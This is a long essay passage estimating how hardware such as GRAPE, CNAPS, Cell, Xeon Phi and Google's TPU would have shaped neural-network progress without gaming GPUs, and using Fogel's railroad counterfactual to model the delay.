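The GF11 was five hundred times as fast as the Convex, so in principle it would have cut the week to twenty minutes. But only 356 of its 566 processors worked reliably, and the program had to throw away absurd results from the faulty hardware. Each processor also had to hold a complete copy of the network, which limited the network to about 170,000 weights. Because the processors combined their weight changes only after each had finished its own examples, the weights changed rarely, and a network might need many more passes through the data. Yang You's group was still working on this problem with large batches in 2017.

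Even without the memory limit, training AlexNet on the GF11, a unique IBM supercomputer, would have taken almost four years. In 2009, twenty years after the GF11, Raina's group at Stanford used a gaming card that handled about 26 billion weights a second, nearly thirty times as many, though with a somewhat different training method.

The programs for the CM-2 and the GF11 were mainly demonstrations of speed, and neither led to a well-known network. Branwen thinks the field needed years of trial and error, but the machines were too scarce for anyone to do that on them.

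### Why supercomputers stopped having their own chips

By 1989 the microprocessors in workstations ran programs that handled one number at a time faster than supercomputers did. Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory predicted that these "killer micros" would take over the rest too, and that future supercomputers would consist of thousands of them. In the online argument that followed, the programmer Eric Raymond gave the economic reason: "speed goes where the volume market is". Chip makers with millions of customers could spend far more on each new design than supercomputer makers could.

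McCalpin (1989), in *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS*, argued that makers of ordinary chips had a financial reason to leave out the memory bandwidth a vector unit needs. A vector unit has to move 24 bytes every clock cycle, reading two 8-byte numbers and writing a third, and ordinary programs don't need that much. The argument still held twenty years later, when the Core i7-960 could move about 10 bytes per cycle, shared among four cores. Gamers were the mass market that would pay for more bandwidth.

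Brooks was still right about what would happen to supercomputers. In the early 1990s their makers realised that they could spread the cost of designing a processor over hundreds of machines at best, so they bought commercial ones. Thinking Machines put Sun's workstation chips in its last model, and Cray used a processor from the computer maker DEC. The first machine made entirely of off-the-shelf parts joined the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 1997. By June 2004 such machines made up more than 60% of the list, and the National Research Council judged them about ten times as cost-effective for programs in which the processors seldom need to communicate.

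So scientists did get cheap arithmetic, but only by using chips made for a bigger market. In Case A that market would have been PCs and servers, and scientists who wanted a more parallel chip would have had to pay for it themselves.

### GRAPE

A group of astrophysicists at the University of Tokyo designed its own chips, called GRAPE, to simulate star clusters. Such a simulation has to calculate the pull of every star on every other star, which means repeating a small set of operations an enormous number of times. The GRAPE chips did only this, and an ordinary workstation did everything else. GRAPE-4, finished in 1995, cost about $2 million and reached a trillion FLOP/s. The first general-purpose machine of similar speed, in 1997, cost around $50 million, according to *High-Performance Special-Purpose Computers in Science*. A Japanese public research agency then planned to spend about 500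 million yen on GRAPE-6, which reached 64 trillion FLOP/s in 2002.

GRAPE shows the difficulty of making chips for a small market. The up-front cost of having a chip made rose from about $200,000 for GRAPE-4 to more than $1 million for GRAPE-6. The designers expected it to reach $3 million for the next chip, which they describe in *GRAPE-6* as a lot for a small field. The boards had many defects, mostly from bad soldering, and the designers concluded that anything so complex is difficult to manufacture in small numbers.

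GRAPE could not train a neural network, because its circuits computed only gravity. Its successor, GRAPE-DR, might have been able to. *Modeling Dense Stellar Systems* (2007) describes it as a chip of many simple, programmable processors with a peak of 512 billion FLOP/s, about one and a half times that of a GeForce 8800 GTX. All the processors followed the same instruction, as in the Connection Machine, but the designers had removed most of the processors' memory and the network between them to make room for arithmetic units (*Modified SIMD architecture suitable for single-chip implementation*).

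This counts against the argument that only gamers could have paid. If a few astronomers could get a chip of that speed made for about $3 million up front, the $500 million guessed earlier for designing a generation of GPUs looks excessive. Shared among 10,000 buyers, $3 million is $300 each. But that sum leaves out the designers' salaries, and the chip was much simpler than a GPU. It had little memory of its own and none of the compilers and libraries that made CUDA attractive, which a neural network researcher would probably have missed most.

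In our world, GRAPE-DR also arrived too late. Schive, Chien and colleagues built a cluster of 32 GeForce 8800 GTX cards at National Taiwan University for about $32,000, which they described in *Graphic-Card Cluster for Astrophysics (GraCCA)* (2007). They estimated that it did about 35 times as much work per dollar as GRAPE-6, and it could also run other programs. GRAPE-DR would not have faced that competition in Case A.

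### ClearSpeed and Blue Gene

ClearSpeed, a British company that began as a graphics company called PixelFusion, made a chip with 96 small processors for scientific calculation. Its investors paid for the design. From about 2005 it sold a plug-in board with two of the chips for several thousand dollars. The board did about 50 billion FLOP/s on matrix products in 64-bit arithmetic and used little electricity. The Tokyo Institute of Technology bought 360 boards for its TSUBAME supercomputer in 2006, but ClearSpeed never had many customers of that size. By about 2009 it had faded from the market, and the institute was adding Nvidia cards to TSUBAME.

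IBM started Blue Gene in 1999 with $100 million of its own money, at first to study how proteins fold. The US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, became the main customer. Blue Gene used many slow, efficient chips, adapted from a processor that IBM sold for use inside other equipment. A cabinet of 1,024 chips with a peak of 5.7 trillion FLOP/s cost about $1.5 million in 2004. Blue Gene machines were the world's fastest from late 2004 to 2008, and again briefly in 2012, before IBM let the line end. The design succeeded as a supercomputer, but IBM had no reason to sell single chips to individuals.

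### Cell and Larrabee

The two chips closest to a student's budget originated in graphics. Sony, Toshiba and IBM spent about $400 million developing Cell for the PlayStation 3 games console. Cell had one ordinary processor and eight simple ones for arithmetic. Programmers could use six of the eight on the console, for about 154 billion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. The console cost $499 in 2006 and could run Linux until Sony removed that option in 2010. Some scientists linked consoles into cheap clusters, and the US Air Force used about 1,700 consoles. But the console had only 256 million bytes of main memory, and AlexNet's weights alone take up 240 million.

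IBM made Los Alamos a version of Cell with much faster 64-bit arithmetic. Nearly 13,000 of these chips went into Roadrunner, which cost over $100 million and in 2008 became the first machine to exceed a quadrillion FLOP/s on the standard supercomputing test. IBM canceled the next version of the chip in 2009, and Los Alamos switched Roadrunner off in 2013. The Department of Energy had paid to adapt the chip, but the console business had paid for most of its development.

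Intel designed Larrabee to compete with Nvidia's and ATI's gaming cards. It had dozens of simplified PC processors on one chip, each with a unit that handled sixteen 32-bit numbers at once. Intel cancelled the graphics card in December 2009 and turned the design into Xeon Phi, an accelerator for scientists. The first models went on sale in late 2012, after AlexNet had won. One reached about two trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and cost $2,649. Intel ended the line a few years later. eWeek's *Supercomputer Sales Drive Growth in HPC Server Space* describes Xeon Phi as an alternative to GPU accelerators, so without GPUs Intel might never have built it.

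The table compares the price and peak speed of supercomputing hardware with those of two gaming cards. The speeds are for 32-bit arithmetic, except Blue Gene's, which is for 64-bit, and GRAPE's, which is for gravity calculations only.

| Hardware | Year | Price | Peak, billion FLOP/s | Dollars per billion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE-6 board | 2002 | $50,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Blue Gene cabinet | 2004 | $1.5 million | 5,700 | 260 |
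| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | $499 | 154 | 3.20 |
| GeForce 8800 GTX | 2006 | $599 | 346 | 1.70 |
| GeForce GTX 580 | 2010 | $499 | 1,580 | 0.30 |
| Xeon Phi | 2012 | $2,649 | 2,000 | 1.30 |

Chips improved greatly between 2002 and 2006, which explains part of the gap between the top two rows and the rest. Xeon Phi is the fairer comparison. Intel, which had the best factories in the world, released it two years after the GTX 580, and its arithmetic still cost four times as much as the older card's.

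### The size of the market

Money was not the main problem. The research firm IDC put worldwide sales of HPC servers at $9.5 billion in 2010 and $10.3 billion in 2011 (insideHPC, *IDC*, 2012), about three times Nvidia's whole revenue. Earl Joseph of IDC told a US congressional commission that a year's sales came to 112,000 systems containing 3.3 million processors (Joseph, 2012, in *Supercomputers, Technical Servers And Innovation*).

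A parallel chip that won a tenth of those sockets would sell 660,000 copies over two years. Using the earlier guesses of $500 million for the design and $250 to make each card, it would break even at about $1,000 a card, which a keen student could afford.

A tenth would be a large share for a chip with no other market, though. According to IDC (2012), ordinary PC-type processors had 92% of the HPC market in 2012 and Blue Gene had 3%. A chip with Blue Gene's share would sell about 200,000 units in two years and break even at $2,750 each.

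Many scientific programs also gain little from such chips. HPCwire reported in 2010 on a Georgia Tech study of three typical calculations with irregular patterns of data, in which a GPU performed only as well as one or two quad-core CPUs. A company planning for this market could also easily have overestimated its size. In 2006 IDC forecast sales of $14.3 billion for 2010, according to HPCwire's *IDC Meeting at SC06 Includes Five Year Forecast* (2006), which was about 50% more than actual sales.

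Governments could have made up the difference. In 2006 DARPA awarded Cray and IBM a total of nearly $500 million to develop more productive supercomputers. By the earlier guess, that would have paid for one GPU design, but the money went to complete systems. Cray's used Intel's standard server processors, and IBM's used a processor from its business servers. In 2010 DARPA gave Nvidia about $25 million for research on far more efficient machines, and in 2012 the Department of Energy divided about $62 million among several companies, including Nvidia, for similar work. Both sums were small compared with Nvidia's own research spending.

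None of these programmes aimed to produce a cheap card. Agencies wanted the fastest possible machine for weapons, weather and codebreaking, and a $500 version would have been a by-product that needed other buyers. When the Department of Energy did want cheap computing power, it bought GPUs from Nvidia, the games industry's supplier. Titan, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee opened in the autumn of 2012, contained 18,688 of them. At its benchmark speed, it could have done all of AlexNet's arithmetic in under half a minute if anyone had known how to divide the work, but researchers had to apply for time on it.

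In Case A, there is perhaps a four in five chance that some programmable parallel chip for scientists would have been on sale by 2012, since GRAPE-DR, ClearSpeed and Blue Gene each got part of the way there without gamers' money. The chance that it would have cost $500 seems more like one in ten. It would most likely have cost between $2,000 and $5,000 and included 64-bit arithmetic that neural networks didn't need. At that price, a student could not have bought one out of curiosity, and a professor with a grant to buy several would first have needed a reason to try neural networks on them.

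## Could chips built for neural networks have come first?

In Case A, the world with no mass market for 3D games, engineers could have skipped general-purpose parallel chips and designed one for neural networks alone. Engineers in our world tried this long before anyone trained a network on a gaming card. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers, lists 17 such machines from the late 1980s and 1990s, by makers including Intel, IBM, Siemens, Philips and Texas Instruments. None of them lasted, but Google's chip, which arrived about twenty years later, did.

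### Analog chips

Intel announced the 80170 in 1989 and called it ETANN, for "electrically trainable analog neural network". According to the Computer History Museum, it had 64 neurons and 10,240 weights. Each weight was stored as an electric charge trapped in a memory cell. The cell turned an input voltage into a current that depended on both the input and the weight, and the currents from all of a neuron's cells added up on a shared wire. The chip therefore multiplied and added without digital arithmetic circuits.

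In a survey of the neural chips of the time, Intel's Mark Holler put ETANN's speed at 2 billion connections a second, where a connection means one multiplication and one addition. Even in 1995, a good workstation performed only about 10 million a second. But ETANN's analog arithmetic was imprecise. Its sums were accurate to 6 bits, or 64 levels, according to WikiChip. That was enough to run some networks but far too coarse for training. Intel sold a separate training system that customers connected to a PC.

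Few customers had a use for Intel's neural network chip. The composer David Tudor, who played for the Merce Cunningham Dance Company, worked with Intel on an electronic instrument built around it, and someone tried to use it to guide a missile. The columnist John C. Dvorak wrote that "nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing". But Holler, Intel's neural network manager, predicted with his co-authors in *A Neural-Network Audio Synthesizer* that within a decade more neural networks would run in hardware than in software.

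Intel next developed a digital chip, the Ni1000, with a small company called Nestor and money from the US Navy and ARPA (DARPA's name at the time). The chip compared each input with up to 1,024 stored patterns and could classify about 33,000 inputs a second. Tech Monitor wrote that it should provide the breakthrough if neural networks were ever to become "more than a lab curiosity". But the chip was built to compare patterns and could not do the matrix products that the revival later relied on, so it would have been little use to Krizhevsky even if it had sold well.

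Bell Labs, where LeCun worked, also built analog chips. *Analog CMOS Neural Network with 32k Connections and a Programmable Architecture* (1990) describes one with 256 neurons, each with 128 connections. It computed more than 100 billion connections a second on less than a watt, but each weight could take only two values. Its successor, ANNA, stored 4,096 weights of 6 bits each as charges on tiny capacitors, which needed regular refreshing. In 1992 the Bell Labs group reported that ANNA could read 1,000 handwritten digits a second, almost as accurately as the same network on an ordinary computer.

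The laboratory that made ANNA was its only real user. The group trained the network on ordinary computers and then copied the weights to the chip. The group's commercial cheque readers apparently ran their networks in software instead, presumably because banks didn't need one machine to read 1,000 digits a second. In 1995 AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, announced that it would break itself up, and this scattered the people who might have continued the work.

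### Digital chips that could train

Dan Hammerstrom founded Adaptive Solutions in Oregon to sell a digital design called CNAPS. He explains his choices in Naval Research Reviews' *Science to Applications* (1995). An analog chip usually has one algorithm wired into it, which makes it a poor choice while researchers are still changing their algorithms. He also points out that a very fast chip helps little if it speeds up only a small part of a program. Running 80% of the work 20 times faster makes the whole program about four times faster, while running 20% of the work 1,000 times faster makes it only about 1.25 times faster.

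A CNAPS chip had 64 simple processors, each with 4 KB of memory, and all followed the same instruction. Suppose a layer has 64 neurons and 64 inputs. Each processor holds the weights of one neuron. The chip sends the first input to all the processors at once, and each multiplies it by its own weight and adds the product to a running total. After 64 steps, the chip has done 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, and the layer is finished. At 25 million steps a second, one chip computed 1.6 billion connections a second. It was one of the largest processor chips anyone had made, and Adaptive Solutions built 80 processors into it so that it would still have 64 if 16 were faulty.

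CNAPS could train networks as well as run them. Four chips together could update about a billion weights a second, which Hammerstrom puts at almost a thousand times the speed of a Sparc2, a common workstation. Tech Monitor reported the company's claim at launch that CNAPS trained networks more than 100 times faster than a Cray 2 supercomputer.

The chip's memory was a tighter limit. Training took six bytes per weight, because the processors also had to store a second copy of the weights for passing errors backwards and a running total of the changes to each weight. One chip could therefore hold about 41,000 weights. LeCun's 1998 document reader would have fit on two chips, but AlexNet would have needed nearly 1,500.

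Sharp and Mitsubishi both used CNAPS in prototypes that recognised about 4,000 printed Japanese characters with more than 99% accuracy. Neither prototype had become a product by 1995. Navy researchers in California used CNAPS to process images for missiles. Adaptive Solutions also sold it as an accelerator for Adobe Photoshop, which suggests there were too few neural network customers to support the company. CNAPS had faded from the market by the end of the decade.

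Siemens built a larger machine, SYNAPSE-1, around a chip that multiplied sixteen pairs of 16-bit numbers at a time. The chip passed data along a chain of multipliers so that each number fetched from memory was used in several multiplications. With eight chips, the machine reached about 5 billion connections a second. Hammerstrom, a competitor, judged the design efficient but inflexible, and the machine seems to have had few users outside research.

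The 1990s chip that came closest to doing what gaming cards did later was probably SPERT-II, from the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. Beck, Johnson and Morgan helped design it for their own work on speech recognition with large networks. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), the institute put 25 SPERT-II machines into use from 1995. The machines trained networks 20 times faster than a SPARC-20 workstation. The designers found that 16-bit weights were too coarse for training, so they used two 16-bit numbers for each weight. By February 1996 the institute was using the machines by default for new speech experiments (*CNS-1 Progress Report*, 1996).

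So a university-sized group had a fast, programmable chip for training neural networks, and used it every day, thirteen years before Raina's group at Stanford published its results on gaming cards. The chip did not start a revival, and if Jeff Dean of Google is right about how far behind the hardware was, that is because a factor of 20 was too small. Dean, who wrote his 1990 undergraduate thesis on training one network with 64 processors, writes in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022) that neural networks turned out to need about a million times the computing power of 1990, and that such computers began to appear around 2008.

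Faster CPUs explain only part of this, though Dean credits Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors. At 50% a year, CPUs would have become about 1,500 times as fast in those 18 years. The rest had to come from parallel computing, on GPUs or on many machines. In 1995 a CPU would have been about eight times as fast as in 1990, and a neural chip with a hundredfold lead would have been about 800 times as fast as the 1990 CPU.

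### Why CPUs were hard to beat

The chips of the 1990s also had to stay ahead of ordinary processors. The usual estimate, from the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson, is that CPUs got about 52% faster every year from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. At that rate, a special chip that starts out ten times as fast as a CPU loses its lead in less than six years. If it takes two years to design, CPUs more than double in speed before it goes on sale.

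*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2019) models when a buyer should choose a specialized chip over CPUs. A specialized chip costs more than a CPU, so the same money could buy a series of CPUs over time, each faster than the last. The specialized chip is worth buying if it would do more work than the series over the same period.

If *g* is the yearly improvement of CPUs and *T* is the number of years of CPUs that the same money would buy, the special chip breaks even when its initial speed advantage is

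((1 + *g*)^*T* − 1) ÷ (*T* × ln(1 + *g*))

The top line grows with the work improving CPUs do over *T* years, and the bottom line compares that work with a chip whose speed never changes. To find *T*, Thompson and Spanuth assume that a CPU costs about $50 to make, plus $50 for its share of the design cost, and that people replace it every four years. A special chip also costs $50 to make, plus its own design cost divided by the number of buyers.

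For a 1995 neural chip ten times as fast as a CPU, with CPUs improving at 50% a year, the formula gives a *T* of 8.9 years. That is worth $223 of CPUs, so a buyer should pay at most that much for the chip, of which $173 can go towards the design. If the design cost $10 million, a guess for that period, the maker needs about 58,000 buyers. Even a chip a hundred times as fast would need about 29,000. The Berkeley institute had 25 machines, and nothing suggests that CNAPS or SYNAPSE-1 sold in the tens of thousands.

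By 2013 the price-performance of CPUs was improving by only about 8% a year. Designing a chip had become more expensive, costing around $30 million with slightly older technology. For a chip ten times as fast as a CPU, *T* is now 47 years, so a buyer could pay up to $1,174 and the maker would need about 27,000 buyers. If CPUs had still been improving by 50% a year, the maker would have needed about 173,000.

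The model can't be taken literally here, because nobody keeps a chip for 47 years. A sensible buyer with $1,174 would buy nearly twelve CPUs at once and, if the work divided well, do slightly better than with the special chip. The special chip must cost no more than ten CPUs to beat that option, which raises the number of buyers it needs to about 32,000. This correction is small, and slower CPUs still cut the number of buyers needed by about four-fifths.

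CPU speeds began improving more slowly in the mid-2000s because chips could not run much faster without overheating. That limit did not depend on games, so the same slowdown would have happened in Case A. From about 2008, a neural chip was a much better investment than CNAPS had been, provided that tens of thousands of people, or one very large company, wanted to run neural networks.

### Chips that users can rewire

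A researcher without tens of thousands of customers could avoid the design cost by using an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose circuits the user can rewire after buying it. LeCun's group, by then at New York University, did this. In 2009 Clément Farabet, LeCun and colleagues described CNP, an FPGA design that ran convolutional networks and could detect faces in video. Their 2011 design, NeuFlow, sorted every part of a street scene into one of 20 categories, such as road or building, at 12 frames a second. It used about 10 watts, roughly a tenth of what a laptop used, and the group reported speed-ups of up to 100 times in real applications.

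Both designs ran networks that the group had already trained on other machines. They were meant for robots and small aircraft, where power is scarce, and did not shorten researchers' experiments. The circuits that make an FPGA rewirable also take up space and slow it down.

Google began its project with FPGAs but gave them up because they could not compete with the GPUs of the time, Jouppi and colleagues write. In Case A, FPGAs would have been compared with CPUs, and they did better against those. Microsoft put FPGAs into its data centres in 2015, and its first version ran convolutional networks 2.3 times as fast as a server with two 16-core CPUs. That is a modest gain, and programmers had to write long programs in a language for designing circuits to get the best performance. FPGAs might have kept some laboratories going without GPUs, but they would have been even harder to use than the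 shaders of 2005.

### Google's TPU

Google's engineers had discussed putting GPUs, FPGAs or custom chips into their data centres since 2006. They decided against it each time because the few programs that would benefit could run on spare CPUs at no extra cost, and "it's hard to improve on free". In 2013 they calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks recognised the speech, Google would have to double its data centres. In the slides for a conference talk, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, they gave a higher figure, two to three times the whole fleet of machines if it had only CPUs.

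The Register's *Revealed* (2017) estimated the cost of doubling Google's data centres at perhaps $15 billion, assuming 15 sites at a billion dollars each. That figure is very rough, but even if it is ten times too high, spending tens of millions to design a chip was an easy decision. Google also didn't have to find 30,000 buyers, since it was the only customer. Its engineers designed and built the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and had it running in data centres within 15 months, in 2015.

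Most of the TPU's arithmetic happens in one matrix unit, a grid of 256 by 256 cells that multiply 8-bit whole numbers. The chip first loads one weight into each cell. Then the inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right at each clock tick. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to the sum arriving from the cell above, and passes the new sum to the cell below. The sum that leaves the bottom of the grid is one neuron's total for those inputs. Engineers call this a systolic design, and SYNAPSE-1 and some other neural machines of the 1990s had smaller versions of it.

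The chip reads each input from its main on-chip memory once and uses it 256 times, which saves a lot of energy. It has 65,536 cells, each doing two operations per clock cycle, and runs at 700 million cycles a second, for a peak of about 92 trillion operations a second.

Real networks got much less than that. The earlier example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, has a million weights, which fill 16 loads of the grid. At 200 examples per load, the arithmetic takes about 5 microseconds. But the weights take up a million bytes, and the TPU's memory delivers 34 billion bytes a second, so loading them takes about 29 microseconds. The grid would be busy about a sixth of the time. Jouppi and colleagues measured 11 to 13% on two of Google's fully connected networks.

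They compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and with one of the two chips on Nvidia's K80 card, both of which Google had in its data centres in 2015. The last column gives each chip's speed relative to the CPU on six networks that Google used in its products. The lower figure is an average with the six weighted equally, and the higher one is an average weighted by how much Google used each.

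| Chip | Peak, trillion operations/s | Memory bandwidth, billion bytes/s | Power when busy, watts | Speed on Google's networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haswell CPU | 1.3 | 51 | 145 | 1 |
| K80 GPU | 2.8 | 160 | 98 | 1.1–1.9 |
| TPU | 92 (8-bit) | 34 | 40 | 14.5–29.2 |

The GPU, a K80, did badly because of deadlines. One of the networks had to answer within 7 milliseconds, so Google could not wait to collect a large batch of examples, and the K80 reached only 37% of its speed without the limit. Training has no such deadline, so this comparison is weak evidence of how the chips would have performed there.

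The comparison also favors the TPU somewhat. The CPU used floating-point numbers, and when Google's engineers rewrote one network to use 8-bit numbers on the CPU, it ran about 3.5 times faster. If all six networks had gained as much, the TPU's advantage over the CPU in speed per watt would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. Nvidia's newer P40 card, which came too late for the comparison, could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The TPU was still clearly ahead of anything Google could buy in 2015.

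But the first TPU could only run networks that another machine had trained. It calculated with whole numbers, which were too coarse for training. ETANN had a similar limitation. Google bought ordinary GPUs for training until its second TPU, announced in 2017, which used floating-point numbers and could train networks itself.

### Where the demand for the TPU came from

In its 2013 calculation, Google assumed that neural networks were already the best way to recognise speech. If that discovery depended on gaming GPUs, the TPU did too, and can't count as an independent route to the revival of neural networks.

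Google's own people give GPUs much of the credit. They write in their slides that training on GPUs "popularized DNNs", or deep neural networks, and Jouppi and colleagues write that GPUs provided enough computing to develop deeper ones. AIwire (2017) quotes a blog post in which Norm Jouppi dates the need for TPUs to about six years earlier, when Google began using deep learning in more and more products. That would be around 2011, after the Toronto group had used GPUs to show that deep networks could beat the standard speech models, and at about the time of Microsoft's result on telephone conversations.

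By 2012 Google was training speech networks on CPUs, using its DistBelief software, as well as on GPUs. Most likely, researchers learned on GPUs that the method worked, and Google then trained its own versions on whatever hardware it had.

CPUs might have led to the same discovery. The Microsoft network had about 45 million weights and trained on 309 hours of speech, cut into 100 slices a second, or 111 million examples. At 6 FLOP per weight for each example and a guessed ten passes through the data, training would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, two-thirds of what AlexNet took. The two-processor server of 2012 described earlier would have needed between ten days and a month. Microsoft and Google could both have afforded many such servers, and unlike photographs, speech already had large labelled collections and a product that any improvement would help.

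Some researchers would also have tried to train speech networks without GPUs. The Berkeley institute had kept training them that way through the 1990s, when they were out of fashion. Its networks were too small to displace the standard methods, but the idea never disappeared from the field. So GPUs probably affected when the demand behind the TPU arose more than whether it arose. Once that demand existed, Google's calculation would have been much the same in Case A, because its alternative was to buy more CPUs, and the K80 was hardly faster than a CPU at running networks.

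That story is weaker for training. Without GPUs to buy, Google would have had to keep training on CPUs or ask for a floating-point chip from the start. SPERT-II shows that a small team could design a training chip in the 1990s, so the knowledge existed. But a floating-point chip would have been harder to finish in 15 months, and its first users would have been Google's own researchers. Google did not sell its first TPU and started renting out the second only in 2018, so a student in Toronto could not have bought either.

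### What purpose-built chips do now

Deep learning suits special chips partly because it tolerates low precision, as Dean explains. It usually needs only 16-bit numbers for training and 8-bit or even 4-bit ones for running a network. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip. Google now connects thousands of TPUs into single machines for training. Amazon, Meta and Intel have designed their own neural network chips, and investors have funded many start-ups, including Cerebras, Graphcore and SambaNova.

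These chips can train the largest models. Google has trained its Gemini models on TPUs since the first ones in 2023. Apple trained the server version of its language model on 8,192 TPUs in 2024. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would use up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due to come online in 2026. It also uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. So chips that don't descend from gaming hardware can do everything today's AI needs from hardware, although they all came after work on GPUs had shown that neural networks were worth building chips for.

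Nvidia still sells far more AI hardware than anyone else, but its data-centre chips have become more like the TPU. Since 2017 they have included special circuits for multiplying small matrices at low precision, which perform most of the computation in training. The largest can no longer render games at a useful speed.

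## How long would the revival have been delayed?

Without gaming cards, researchers would still have had CPUs, expensive accelerators built for scientists and, eventually, chips designed for neural networks. All of these could do the arithmetic, but researchers would have had to wait for one of them to become cheap enough. Economic historians have argued about a similar question about railroads since the 1960s.

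### Fogel's railroads

In the early 1850s boats carried six times as much freight as trains in the United States, and by 1889 trains carried five times as much as boats. Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, argued that this shift is weak evidence for the view, once held by most historians, that the country could not have grown as it did in the nineteenth century without railroads. If trains and canal boats offer nearly the same service, a slightly lower price is enough for trains to take all the traffic, and losing the trains would cost the country only that small difference in price.

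Robert Fogel, who later won a Nobel prize partly for this work, called the difference the social saving. It is what it would have cost to move the goods Americans shipped in a year between the same places without railroads, minus what they actually paid. The result depends heavily on the alternative. Leunig (2010) recounts in *Social savings* that railroads saved more than a third of national income in 1890 if the only alternative was the horse-drawn wagon. For long-distance farm trade, with canals as the alternative, they saved about 1%.

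For his 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Fogel also worked out what people would have built instead of railroads. He planned 37 extra canals, 5,000 miles in all, and checked the routes and gradients as an engineer would. He estimated that, even without the new canals, railroads saved no more than 2.7% of national output in 1890 on shipping farm goods, and no more than 4.7% on all freight.

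In a review of the book, the economic historian Lance Davis writes that without railroads, Americans would have reached the income per person of 1 January 1890 by 31 March 1890. Three months looks too short for a loss of 2.7%. If income per person grew by 2% a year (a round guess), making up that loss would take about sixteen months. But the conversion is still useful, because dividing a loss by a growth rate gives a delay.

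### What the railroad estimate missed

The main objection is that Fogel counted only what shippers saved. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) argue in *Growth Off the Rails* that nineteenth-century factories were producing too little because of high markups, scarce credit and similar obstacles, so an extra dollar spent on production yielded more than a dollar of goods. Railroads gave factories access to more customers, and the country gained from the resulting expansion as well as from cheaper freight. The gain from expansion adds 5.5% of national output to Fogel's 2.7%, roughly tripling his estimate. If fewer people would have lived in the United States without railroads, the loss rises to 27%.

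Paul David made a related point in 1969 about industries whose costs fall as they grow, and suggested that the true benefit could be ten times Fogel's figure. David named no such industries, Leunig notes, but Leunig gives the example of the Sears mail-order business, whose 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages.

Fogel's estimate for his proposed canals also looks too high. He thought they would make up 30% of the loss on short hauls between farms and markets. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) calculated transport costs between every pair of counties and found that the canals would have made up only 13% of the lost value of farmland. Canals could have brought most farmland within 40 miles of a waterway, but railroads came much closer to the farms.

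The same arguments apply to gaming cards. Quoting a hundredfold speed-up over a single-threaded CPU program is like making the comparison with wagons. The fair comparison is with a tuned program on the best machine that people would have bought instead. The objection about factories applies even more strongly, because neural networks were neglected before 2012 and one more experiment was probably worth far more than it cost. Cheap cards led people to run many more experiments, and a price comparison misses the value of those. Having to apply for time at a supercomputer centre was also like having a canal 40 miles away, while a gaming card sat under the student's desk.

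### A formula for the delay

CPUs kept getting cheaper for the same performance, so they would eventually have matched any given gaming card. Suppose the card does *r* times as much work per dollar as a CPU, and the CPU's price-performance doubles every *T* years. The CPU then has to double log₂ *r* times to catch up (three times if *r* is 8, for example). A laboratory willing to spend *s* times as much on hardware has to wait only until the gap has shrunk to *s*. So

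delay = *T* × log₂(*r* / *s*)

Here *T* is two years, the usual reading of Moore's law, and *s* is 1, meaning that a laboratory will spend no more than it spent on cards. The delay is 2.6 years if *r* is 2.5, the average in Intel's 2010 comparison. It is 6.6 years if *r* is 10, and 12 years if *r* is 70, about the largest advantage that Raina's group at Stanford measured. These are ratios of speed, but the CPUs and cards cost broadly similar amounts, so they also serve as rough ratios of speed per dollar.

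Spending more shortens the delay. If *r* is 10 and the laboratory will spend four times as much, the delay falls from 6.6 years to 2.6. If *s* is larger than *r*, the formula gives a negative number, which means the price of hardware did not hold the laboratory back.

The delay grows with the logarithm of *r*, so doubling *r* adds only *T* years. People have argued most about *r*, but a mistake about *T* usually matters more, because the whole estimate is proportional to *T*.

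### How fast did CPUs improve?

Published values of *T* for the years after 2006 differ by a factor of almost seven. In *2019 recent trends in Geekbench score per CPU price*, a study for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal divided CPUs' scores on a general speed test by their prices. From 2006 to 2020, the best chips' score per dollar rose about 16% a year, which makes *T* 4.7 years. Bergal also cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that arithmetic speed per dollar rose tenfold every 7.7 years between 1940 and 2008, which makes *T* 2.3 years.

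Two price indexes give very different values of *T* for the years around AlexNet. *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports that the US government's price index for microprocessors fell by 8% a year from 2008 to 2013, which would make *T* more than eight years. The paper's own index, which adjusts prices for quality, fell by 43% a year, so a dollar bought 75% more performance each year and *T* was only 1.2 years.

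None of these figures measures matrix multiplication, which training depends on. CPUs got better at it unusually quickly in these years because the number of operations each core could do at once doubled twice between 2009 and 2014. Among desktop chips, Intel's i7-960, at about $570, had a peak of 18 billion FLOP/s per hundred dollars. Intel's Core i7-4770K of June 2013, at about $340, had 132 billion, and AMD's Ryzen 7 3700X of July 2019, at $329, had 280 billion. So price-performance doubled every 1.3 years until 2013 and every 5.6 years after that. Other chips would give somewhat different numbers. Memory bandwidth hardly improved before 2013, so the gains apply only to large batches.

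The table gives the delay in years for each value of *T*, with *s* = 1. The column for 2.5 also applies to a laboratory that faces a tenfold gap but will spend four times as much.

| Measure of CPU price-performance | *T*, years | *r* = 2.5 | *r* = 10 | *r* = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted prices, 2008–2013 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| Moore's law | 2 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 12 |
| Arithmetic per dollar, 1940–2008 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 7.7 | 14 |
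| Three desktop chips, 2009–2019 | 1.3, then 5.6 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 22 |
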